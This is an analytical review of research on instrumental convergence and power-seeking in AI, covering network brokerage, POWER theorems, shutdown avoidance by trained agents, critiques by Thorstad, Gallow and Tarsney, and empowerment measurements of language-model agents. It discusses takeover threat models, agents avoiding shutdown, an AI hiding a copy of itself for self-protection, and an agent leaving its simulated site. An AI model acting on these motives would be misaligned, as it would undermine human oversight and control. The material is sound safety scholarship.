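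When β is positive, it can be read as the probability that someone passes on an order they receive. Suppose a company president's only direct subordinate is an office manager, who has two secretaries. With α = 1, the office manager scores 2 and the president scores 1 + 2β, the expected number of orders given because of the president. The president has more influence than the office manager only if the manager passes on more than half of the orders.

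The weak point is the choice of β. Bonacich knew the results before he chose a negative value. In the seven-person network, the scores are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 for every β, so the formula can't put E ahead of D. He gets the right order only by changing R so that the Fs count towards the Es' scores but not the reverse, a change he calls ad hoc. Rodan (2020), in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, finds little guidance in the literature on choosing β, although the choice hardly matters in dense networks where few people have only one contact. The bargaining networks aren't like that, and in the largest, nine of the 13 people have only one good partner.

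How much power a position gives depends on the rules of exchange as well as on who knows whom. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* describes an experiment that compared bargaining over binding agreements with reciprocal exchange, in which people do things for each other without negotiating terms. The paper predicted that people in strong positions would use their power less in reciprocal exchange, and the results partly supported its predictions.

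Some evidence of the same pattern comes from outside the laboratory. Bonacich reports that he and Roy studied American railroads in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, using the directors that companies shared. They found that the powerful railroads were at the centres of separate business communities, while those at the centre of the whole network weren't particularly important.

### Brokers between groups

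Standing between other people can still be useful. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls a gap between groups that have little contact a "structural hole", and a broker is someone whose relationships cross it. According to *Network Brokerage* (Kwon et al., 2020), the idea draws on both betweenness and the benefits of having exclusive exchange partners. D had betweenness, but E had exclusive partners, since each F depended on E for a good deal.

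In his earlier book, *Structural Holes*, Burt argues that brokers get information that people inside one group don't have, and that they can influence the terms on which the groups deal with each other. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) explains that brokers have this information because opinions and behaviour vary less within groups than between them, so someone with contacts in several groups knows more ways of doing things. Burt found that people whose networks crossed structural holes had a disproportionate share of the high pay, good evaluations, promotions and good ideas.

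Some of this correlation may run the other way, since talented people probably find it easier to make friends in other departments. It also concerns success within organizations, where most people want roughly the same things. A promotion is useful evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that a broker could have reached many different outcomes.

The benefits also seem to depend on direct contacts. *Secondhand brokerage* (Burt, 2007), a study of managers, bankers and analysts, found that moving information between people the broker knew only through others often had little or no value. An agent that wanted this kind of influence would therefore have to build many relationships itself, because befriending one well-connected person wouldn't provide most of the benefit.

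Brokerage had much larger effects in Renaissance Florence. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, coded nine kinds of relationship between elite families, including marriages, business partnerships, loans, patronage and friendships. They argue that the Medici gained political control because of gaps in the elite network that "the Medici alone spanned". In 1434, Cosimo de' Medici used the resulting political party to take over the state.

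Cosimo held few public offices, and none for long. He served three two-month terms as Gonfalonier of Justice, spent one year as a bank official and sat on a few commissions. Foreign princes nevertheless went to his private palace to settle international affairs, which annoyed the officials they bypassed.

Cosimo de' Medici also behaved much like an agent that wants to stay at a hub. He rarely gave speeches, and people who came to him with urgent requests usually left with little more than a promise to look into the matter. Padgett and Ansell call this style "robust action", which was meant to keep his options open while forcing opponents to commit to theirs.

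They don't think Cosimo planned all this. In their account, the party formed around him, and he realized what he could do with it only during a war with Milan. They also argue that he had no overall utility function to rank his goals as banker, head of a family and political leader. If so, a single reward function can't represent him, and he gained a great deal of power without working out that it would serve his final goals.

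The Medici are one case, and we hear about them because they won. Their position was also less secure than it looks in hindsight, since Cosimo's opponents exiled him shortly before he returned to power.

### Offices, licences and logins

Institutional access (an office, a licence, a login or the authority to sign) is the closest thing in ordinary life to a bottleneck. Money usually has substitutes, but there is no substitute for the authority to prescribe medicine. Someone without a medical licence can write the same words on the same paper as a doctor, but the result isn't a prescription, because that authority is part of what makes a prescription valid.

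How strict the bottleneck is depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is "the patient has a valid prescription", every path goes through a state in which somebody authorized to prescribe has signed one. If it is "the patient has the drug", there are other paths, such as taking it from a relative's medicine cabinet. Likewise, a squatter can live in a house without becoming its legal owner. An agent that cares only about physical results needs institutions less than one whose goals include ownership, citizenship or a law.

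The philosopher John Searle's account of institutions explains where these powers come from. In one of his examples, a tribe builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps people out because they can't climb it. Over time it crumbles to a line of stones, but people still don't cross because they accept the stones as a boundary. The stones now have what Searle calls a status function, which they can perform only because people collectively recognize them as having a certain status. Presidents, property and banknotes also have status functions, which carry rights and duties.

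A power that depends on other people's recognition can therefore disappear without any change in the person who had it. A doctor who loses her licence knows as much medicine as she did the day before, but pharmacists will no longer fill her prescriptions. A login depends only partly on recognition. An organization gives it to people it recognizes as employees, but the computer admits anyone with the right password, including a dismissed employee whose account nobody has closed.

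Revocation affects patient agents most, at least when an outcome requires access to continue. Suppose B1 to B9 are licensed professions, and an agent in any of them has a 1% chance per step of losing its licence, after which it gets reward 0 forever. A is still safe, and rewards are independent and uniform as before.

| Discount rate γ | Goals that lead through H, permanent licence | Goals that lead through H, 1% risk per step |
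|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 45% |

A patient agent normally goes through the hub for more goals than an impatient one does, but here it does so for fewer, because it expects to be without a licence for much of the future it cares about. The figures are for an agent that can't affect its risk of losing the licence. An agent that can affect it has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever issues licences, or to gain influence over them.

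### How other agents change the result

A licensing board withdraws licences in response to what people do, and sometimes to what it thinks they want. If other agents such as the board follow fixed rules, we can treat their responses as part of the environment model. The transition from "has applied for a permit" to "has a permit" then depends on the official who reads the application.

Suppose an agent at H in the ten-outcome example must ask a gatekeeper for permission to enter any of the nine outcomes. If the gatekeeper refuses, the agent ends up at A. The gatekeeper has its own rewards for the ten outcomes and permits only those it prefers to A. The agent knows which outcomes these are and is patient enough to ignore delay.

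| Gatekeeper's goals | Agents that end up in B1 to B9 | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | 90% | 0.91 |
| Unrelated | 71% | 0.80 |
| Opposite | 0% | 0.50 |

In the middle row, A is equally likely to hold any place in the gatekeeper's ranking, so the gatekeeper is equally likely to permit any number of outcomes from zero to nine. If it permits k outcomes, the agent prefers at least one of them to A with probability k/(k + 1). The average over the ten values of k is 71%. If the gatekeeper's goals are the opposite of the agent's, it refuses exactly the outcomes the agent prefers to A, so the agent gains nothing by reaching H.

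The last row also shows a limit of single-agent POWER, which averages over many goals while holding the consequences of each action fixed. This works if the gatekeeper's decisions don't depend on the agent's goals. But if the gatekeeper always wants the opposite of what the agent wants, changing the agent's goal changes how the gatekeeper responds and therefore which outcomes are available, so no single environment model fits every goal.

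Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a post written with Turner, handles this case by using Bayesian games. In such a game, each player first receives a type, which determines their goal. The types come from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows, so one player's goal can carry information about another's. The players then choose actions at the same time, and each player's reward depends on their own type and on everyone's actions. For player i, the definition amounts to

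POWERᵢ(σ) = E[max uᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where σ lists the strategies of all players, σ₋ᵢ those of everyone except i, and uᵢ is the reward that player i expects from action aᵢ when their type is tᵢ. The maximum is over i's actions, and the average is over i's types. Someone on a team project has the most POWER when their colleagues carry out every instruction, and the least when they sabotage everything.

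The post proves a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. A player's POWER is at least the reward they expect from their current strategy, since they could always keep it. The expected rewards add up to c, so the total POWER is at least c, and it is higher if anyone could do better by changing only their own strategy.

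In rock-paper-scissors, for example, let a win count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If both players always choose rock, either could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, neither can gain by switching, and the total is 0. Stavrianos calls the general tendency "power-scarcity": when one player gains power, others tend to lose it, and power becomes scarcer as players improve.

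The theorem supports a narrower conclusion. The total falls because the players stop making mistakes that others could exploit, not because anyone has taken anything. The theorem also applies only to games in which any gain for one player is a loss for others, whereas in most real disputes there is some agreement that both sides prefer to a fight.

For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that total POWER equals the sum of each player's best-case POWER. This can't be true for all strategies. Suppose two flatmates both want to move a sofa that neither can lift alone. If both stay in bed, neither could move it by getting up, so each has a POWER of 0, even though they want the same thing and are in a Nash equilibrium. Players with shared goals can all have a lot of power, but they still have to coordinate.

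Agents with a shared goal can also have a lot of power over one another. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training a team of agents only for its performance on a task can concentrate power in one agent. If that agent fails or turns against the others, it can ruin the whole team's result. They propose explicitly training the agents to limit the concentration of power as well as to perform the task.

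### Power that several agents can share

Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't rivalrous at all. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and they all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers. They are also so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the order, meaning the ability to bring about any possible outcome with certainty.

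This follows from judging each person's power while holding everyone else's dispositions fixed, though it sounds contradictory. The rock-paper-scissors players both had this kind of power when they always chose rock, but they couldn't both have used it to win the same round. The friends don't come into conflict because none of them wants to use their power to order anything else.

Their power is also fragile. If one of them insisted on anchovies, the others could no longer get an anchovy-free pizza just by asking. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, because one agent can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. Seeking power would then involve, to some extent, seeking to disempower others. He leaves the question of exactly when this happens for future work.

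If several people can gain power at once, an AI system could aim to increase their total power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes such an objective, based on a combined measure of people's long-term power. It cautiously suggests that this could be safer than making an AI system maximize a utility function directly. In a constant-sum game at equilibrium, the total is fixed, so the system could make one person more powerful only by making someone else less so.

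## Whether usefulness for most goals predicts pursuit

Even if money, compute or influence were a hub for most goals, that alone wouldn't show that AI systems will try to get it. The argument from usefulness to danger has four steps:

1. The hub would help with most possible goals.
2. The goals of actual agents will be like most possible goals in this respect.
3. Those agents will therefore try to reach the hub.
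4. They will go far enough to disempower humanity.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal realization is the claim that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Bostrom moves from goal realization to goal pursuit with only the word "implying", and the argument about existential risk needs the stronger claim of catastrophic goal pursuit.

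### What it costs to reach a hub

Money is useful to Thorstad, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples. But very few people seek control over all of humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds the same gap between usefulness and pursuit in a case where nobody does anything wrong. A billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. He warns that "the agent will have an incentive to get money" can mean either that money would be useful to have or that it would be rational to pursue. The first claim is easier to establish,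 but only the second helps predict what the agent will do.

The ten-outcome example shows that a hub can be useful for most goals but pursued for few of them. Suppose that going through the hub, H, requires the agent to do something that lowers its reward by a fixed amount at every later step. With independent uniform rewards, a patient agent goes through H for 70% of goals if this amount is 0.2, for 40% if it is 0.5, and for 11% if it is 0.8. But if someone placed the agent at H without it having to do this, it would still be better off there than at A for 90% of goals.

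Some people have told Gallow that these costs will be much lower for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This seems only half right, because the costs also depend on how long a task takes the agent, and that depends on its abilities. Its desires determine how much it minds spending the time, but an agent that can earn a million dollars in an afternoon gives up less of whatever it would otherwise have done.

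In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) is more willing to infer behaviour from incentives. He is sympathetic to the view that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, its behaviour will by default reflect its incentives to seek power. He also takes seriously the possibility that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways won't be very hard if developers actively try. The view about incentives is compatible with the bank example, because an agent that cares about fairness as Thorstad does wouldn't have problematic objectives in Carlsmith's sense. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which goals AI systems will have.

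Even the claim that a hub helps with a goal needs explaining. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one type of account, an act promotes a goal by making success more likely. Sharadin considers this type and one other, and doubts that either supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

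### Avoiding shutdown and seeking resources

Thorstad also objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support a different conclusion from the one the argument about existential risk needs. The theorems suggest that agents would tend to avoid shutdown. This answers people who say that we could just switch off a system that tried to take over, but it doesn't show that a system would try to take over.

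Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to argue for this from their theorems. One is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, both to use them and to stop people from using them against it. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce the agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

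The other way is to say that agents tend to seek power by definition, since Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad replies that in this sense an agent could seek power to save the whales. We can't tell whether the agent would disempower anyone until we know its goals and what it would take to satisfy them.

Thorstad is right that avoiding shutdown and seeking resources are different things, but an agent could have reason to seek resources in order to avoid shutdown. He accepts that the argument would work if agents saw fully disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether it would be necessary depends on the alternatives. For example, a system that can run on a few GPUs might protect itself more easily by hiding a copy than by taking control of every data centre.

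The objection also doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorem is directly about extracting resources. Their result depends instead on whether a resource has the properties their model gives it.

### Goals that fit the training

Thorstad objects to counting permutations because an agent acts only on the goals it has, and this objection applies to shutdown as well. He illustrates it with the environment that has two rooms and a shutdown state. One agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left-hand room at 2 each, and two in the right-hand room at 1 each, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, we get an agent that goes right, and most permutations produce agents that avoid shutdown. These permutations matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced one of those agents, which Thorstad finds implausible for agents that can learn values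 and are trained in reasonably well-chosen environments.

Krakovna and Kramar add training to the model of Turner and colleagues in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They call a goal training-compatible if everything the trained agent does in the states it visited during training is optimal for that goal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

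In their main result, a trained agent arrives in a new state where one action shuts it down. They assume that:

- The agent has learned a goal, which a reward function can represent, and acts optimally for it.
- It is equally likely to have learned any training-compatible goal.
- The model has finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.
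- The agent is patient enough for the repeated visits described below to matter.

The agent visits the shutdown state only once, so it collects that state's reward only once. Let x be another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let V be the expected number of visits to x, discounted for delay. If V is greater than 1 and the agent still prefers shutdown, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than x. Swapping the two rewards gives x the higher one, which the agent can collect repeatedly, so it now avoids shutdown. The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count the new goal as training-compatible too.

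If n states meet the condition on V, there are n such swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Nine such states give 90%, as in the ten-outcome example. A more patient agent has more such states. If the agent needs d steps to reach x and can stay there, V is γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). This is greater than 1 only for states one step away when γ = 0.5, but for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 when γ = 0.99.

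The assumption about negative rewards matters because someone who wants a robot to finish quickly might subtract a little reward for every step it takes. The robot could then prefer shutdown, which would end the penalties.

The swap can also fail if an action the agent could have taken in training, but didn't, leads to the new states. Moving a very high reward to one of those states could make that action the best one, so the agent's training behavior would no longer be optimal.

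Krakovna and Kramar answer part of Thorstad's objection by giving a reason to care about the permuted goals, which is that training doesn't rule them out. But a goal that training doesn't rule out may still be very unlikely, as CoinRun illustrates. Under Krakovna and Kramar's definition, the training-compatible goals include ones that assign the highest reward to an arbitrary patch of floor in the new levels. If the agent had learned a random training-compatible goal, it would probably have headed for somewhere arbitrary. Instead it kept running to the end of the level, so its training had shaped what it did in states it had never visited. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to relax or examine.

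Turner has become more doubtful about the original results too. A footnote to the original paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, contains the same warning he gave about his video game examples, that a trained agent's goals may not match its reward function. They do roughly match in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning. Turner now goes further and agrees with a critic who told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, and he regrets not listening at the time. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan internally using their own utility function.

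### Goals that are bad without being random

Some people argue for catastrophic goal pursuit without assuming that goals are random. They say that training will produce agents with bad goals, and that these agents will seek power. Thorstad replies that a goal can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. An agent that values people drinking green tea a little too much is misaligned, but it has no reason to take over the world. To be dangerous, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that getting enough of it would outweigh the harm.

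The usual reasons to expect such goals are that designers reward the wrong thing and that agents apply the wrong lesson in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that systems trained on most of human knowledge will make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

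This is reasonable evidence that language models understand what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what the models would do, because a question about giving everyone tumours has an obvious right answer. An agent several hours into a task is more likely to face smaller choices, such as whether to use a login nobody told it to use.

### How much random goals favour one choice

Even if an agent's goals were random, most of the tendencies on Bostrom's list might not follow. Gallow assumes that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires except that they meet three conditions. We expect the agent to want every outcome equally, any outcome is as likely to be a given amount better than average as the same amount worse, and knowing how much the agent wants one outcome reveals nothing about how much it wants another. Independent uniform rewards meet all three.

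He also assumes that an outcome includes the act that led to it. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, may prefer not to interrupt its work to turn people into computers. A model that leaves out the interruption can't represent this preference.

Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer act X to act Y as the reverse, so no act can have more than a 50% chance of being the best one available. This is compatible with 90% of goals leading through H, because going to H is the first move in nine of the ten plans available from the start, one for each outcome behind it. Each plan has a 10% chance of being the best, and an agent that compares A with any one of the others is equally likely to prefer either.

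When there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow shows that the agent will tend to favour acts that leave less to chance. He measures this with

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes that the act might lead to. The measure is 1 if the result is certain and lower if the act could lead to many outcomes. The more outcomes an act mixes together, the closer its expected value is likely to be to the average. The same thing happened when the town assigned its flats by lottery. The table shows the effect for a choice among three acts, if the value of each outcome follows the same normal distribution.

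| Act | ‖P‖ | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to one outcome for certain | 1 | 38% |
| Leads to one of two outcomes, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Leads to one of four outcomes, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages in his own illustration. The effect is limited in both directions because each of the n acts in a decision has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best. This minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

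Gallow doesn't think that a tendency to leave less to chance amounts to seeking power. An agent that improves its own mind could leave more to chance, because it can't predict what it will choose afterwards. He adds that keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than destroying it. This last argument is less convincing when the agent knows its own plans, because a capable agent can often make a particular outcome nearly certain, but only if it survives.

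Gallow also finds a tendency to keep one's desires from changing, as Bostrom predicted. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The second tendency Gallow finds is to favour choices that leave more choices for later, as in the ten-outcome example. Gallow says this can overlap with seeking resources or power in particular decisions, but isn't the same thing. For instance, someone who takes a well-paid job with a ten-year contract may gain money but lose choices.

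He finds no tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such. He concludes that the tendencies he does find give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. He grants for this argument that desires are random, although he considers it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task.

### Positions that no measure of power can rank

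Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal, but he proves a limit on what it can predict. He uses the same random agents as before, with goals from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike and meets his other two conditions. In Proposition 5, he shows that no way of ranking every position by power can always identify the one that such an agent is more likely to choose.

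The proof uses a choice between two positions. In one, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, and the rest are then equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, eliminating one gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9, while favouring one gives it a probability of 1/4 and each of the others 1/12.

| What the agent values | Expected value if it eliminates one outcome | Expected value if it favours one outcome |
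|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome at 1, nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent uniform values (average) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly ideal, and "hard to please" if it finds most of them nearly worthless. An easy-to-please agent mainly wants protection against a few bad outcomes, while a hard-to-please one wants to make a few good outcomes more likely. If the values of outcomes are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, 89% of agents prefer to favour one outcome, but a different distribution could reverse this. The choice is a bit like one between a veto and extra votes on a committee, where neither gives a member more power for every purpose.

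Ranking either position first will therefore lead to wrong predictions for some populations of random agents, and we can't predict the choice here if we leave the two unranked. Tarsney infers that we sometimes need to know a fair amount about where an agent's goals come from before we can predict which position it will choose.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the difficulty matters less for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, absolute power has at least as high an expected value as any other position. Absolute power is probably impossible, but expected value changes gradually as an agent's options change, so nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

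A position can be at least as good as every other without being much better. In the price example, 16 units of money give an agent absolute power over the six outcomes, but are no better than 8 units for five out of six goals.

The risk of failure matters too. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power leads to the best outcome, worth 1, if it succeeds and the worst, worth 0, if it fails. An agent that can expect 0.2 without trying should then make the attempt if its chance of success is above 20%, while one that can expect 0.8 should try only if its chance is above 80%. Tarsney similarly makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, or who would have to give up a great deal to seek power.

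His argument is therefore most predictive for a system far more capable than anyone who might oppose it. If AI systems instead have to live among many competitors, as the most powerful people do now, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do. Even for a far more capable system, the argument doesn't specifically predict the pursuit of money, which may not be the easiest way for such a system to gain control.

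Tarsney's agents care only about outcomes, but a real agent might be averse to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers don't start from that ignorance, though, since they can try to train systems to have the aversion. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. He adds that the exact probability may not matter much, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

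### Plans that survive surprises

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, start with an agent that has a fixed goal and doesn't know what might get in its way. They distinguish three kinds of power:

- **Resource control power** is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.
- **Goal robust power** is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens.
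- **Goal agnostic power** is being likely to succeed from the point of view of an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants.

POWER measures goal-agnostic power, while existential risk depends mostly on resource control. Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable agents will converge on goal-robust power, in the form of plans that still work when something goes wrong. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person can change plans. Similarly, controlling the centre of the board helps a chess player against many different replies.

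A plan's robustness depends on the agent's goal and on what the agent can already do. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but she may not want to spend much of her life getting rich instead of proving theorems. Most people would probably accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States, even though a president controls far more resources. An AI system that calculates digits of π will need computers, but its most robust plan might be to maintain an economy that can make and improve chips, instead of seizing the factories.

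A hub has routes to many outcomes, but robustness comes from having several routes to the same one. Suppose an agent wants B1 and can go to either the hub H or another state, J. H has one route to each of nine outcomes, including B1, and each route fails one time in ten, leaving the agent stranded. J leads only to B1, but by two separate routes. Each also fails one time in ten, but the agent can try the second if the first fails. It reaches B1 99% of the time through J and 90% through H, so it chooses J, even though H would suit most other agents better.

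Money can often pay for a taxi, a train or a later flight to the same place, as well as for trips to other places. It is particularly useful when the agent can't tell what will go wrong, because a spare bus ticket helps only if there is another bus. So for many goals, the robustness argument supports keeping some money in reserve, but the amount depends on how large the possible surprises are.

Levinstein and Rushing think an AI system is most likely to seek control over resources if its goal requires large amounts of a material that people also need, or if it sees people, or another AI system they might build, as a threat to its survival. They remain agnostic about how likely this is, because nobody knows what goals such a system will have or which plans will suit its abilities. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's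 existence.

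## What has been measured in artificial agents

Researchers can calculate how useful a state would be to an agent, or they can watch what agents actually do. These methods measure different things, since a state can score highly on POWER or empowerment even if no agent tries to reach it, and an agent can work hard for something that would be useless for any goal but its own.

### POWER in a maze

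Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, calculated POWER for every position in a 31-cell maze. At each step, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. They drew reward functions at random, with an independent uniform reward for each state. They then found the best policy for each reward function and averaged how well the agent did from each cell across the reward functions.

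When γ was 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions. This follows from the b/(b + 1) rule, because such a short-sighted agent gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step. Counting the cell it is in, the agent can choose from two cells at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, so its POWER is about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8 respectively.

When γ was 0.99, POWER was highest near the centre of the maze, which is a short walk from everywhere else. But neighbouring cells differ very little in POWER. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues limits the difference to 0.01, because the agent can always step back.

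These scores don't imply that agents would gather in the centre. Each cell has the highest reward for only one goal in 31, so most patient agents would at most pass through the centre.

### A second agent in the maze

Harris and Suo then added a second agent, calling the first H, for human, and the second A, for AI. H learns the best policy for each of its goals while A moves at random. A then learns its own best policies while H's stay fixed. This order is meant to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that human behavior seems fixed by comparison. The two agents' goals are unrelated. A state now consists of both agents' positions, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 states.

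H generally had less POWER when A had more options. In one comparison with γ = 0.1 and H in the same place, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction. Across all states, the two agents' POWER values were negatively correlated. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

At first the agents could pass through each other. Harris and Suo repeated the calculation with a rule that two agents couldn't occupy the same cell.

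| Discount rate γ | Correlation if agents can share a cell | Correlation if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents less opposed to each other, because both lose options when they are side by side. It made far-sighted agents more opposed, because A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest in the states where it was nearly able to do this. Signs of this appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

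The negative correlations depend heavily on how the agents' rewards are assigned. Harris and Suo gave each agent a separate random reward for every pair of positions, so H's reward for standing in a particular cell changes when A moves. H planned its moves while A was moving at random, so the expected reward for each of H's moves is an average over the places A might go next. The more places there are, the closer that average tends to be to 0.5. If H has four moves and looks only one step ahead, this effect alone gives it a POWER of about 0.67 when A has three moves and 0.65 when A has four, close to the figures Harris and Suo found.

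When the agents can share a cell, a short-sighted H seems to lose POWER mainly because it can't predict A, not because A takes anything from it. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither would affect the other and the correlation would be zero.

The trap in the corridor is more like a real conflict because A removes some of H's options, but A values the trap partly because its random goals include preferences about where H is. Harris and Suo say they based their conclusions on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They would like the experiments repeated with sparser rewards, which they consider more realistic.

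### Empowerment of language-model agents

To calculate POWER, researchers need a complete list of states and the best policy for each goal, which nobody has for an agent browsing the web. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated empowerment instead, using records of what agents had done. Their measure is the average of

log [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

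where the later state is a random number of steps ahead. It is high when knowing the agent's action makes it much easier to predict what happens later.

The original definition of empowerment uses the best possible distribution of actions, while this version uses the agent's actual behaviour, which makes a big difference at a hub. In the ten-outcome example, an agent at H that chose each of the nine outcomes equally often would score the full 3.17 bits for the next step, while one that always went to B1 would score 0, although it had the same options. The measure therefore works best with records of an agent doing many different things, and Song and colleagues gave their agents a variety of tasks.

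The method first converts the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers. A neural network then learns to distinguish the observation that really came later from observations in other records, once using only the present observation and once using the action as well. If the action makes the later observation much easier to identify, the agent's choice probably affected what happened.

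Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly in two text-based games. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as the direct calculations, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low. It scored higher when it had a way out, and higher still when it could push the boxes around.

They then tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble there with reasoning about prices rather than with navigation. The correlation for the pooled WebArena results was only 0.39. All four models are now well behind the best available.

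Some of the high empowerment scores were misleading because they reflected influence over things that didn't matter. Qwen left the simulated version of Reddit for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. This gave it a high score even though it did badly at the tasks. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands and received many different error messages.

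### Logins and the problem of instructions

Song and colleagues also studied something that resembles a real resource. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. It failed without that memory, and so did GPT-4o mini.

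Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (Estimates can fall below zero even though true empowerment can't.) Most of the reliable difference came from the password, which averaged 0.154 bits when valid and −0.112 when invalid. The difference for usernames was smaller and not statistically significant. Song and colleagues point out that a valid username gives the agent no new access without the right password.

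A login therefore scores highly, as we would expect of a state that leads to many others. But the 137 successful logins don't show that GPT-4o tends to collect credentials, because it couldn't do any of the 182 tasks without logging in. The environment was like the ten-outcome example with outcome A removed, where every goal requires passing through H. A better test of whether agents seek access would include tasks they could complete without logging in, and count how often they logged in anyway.

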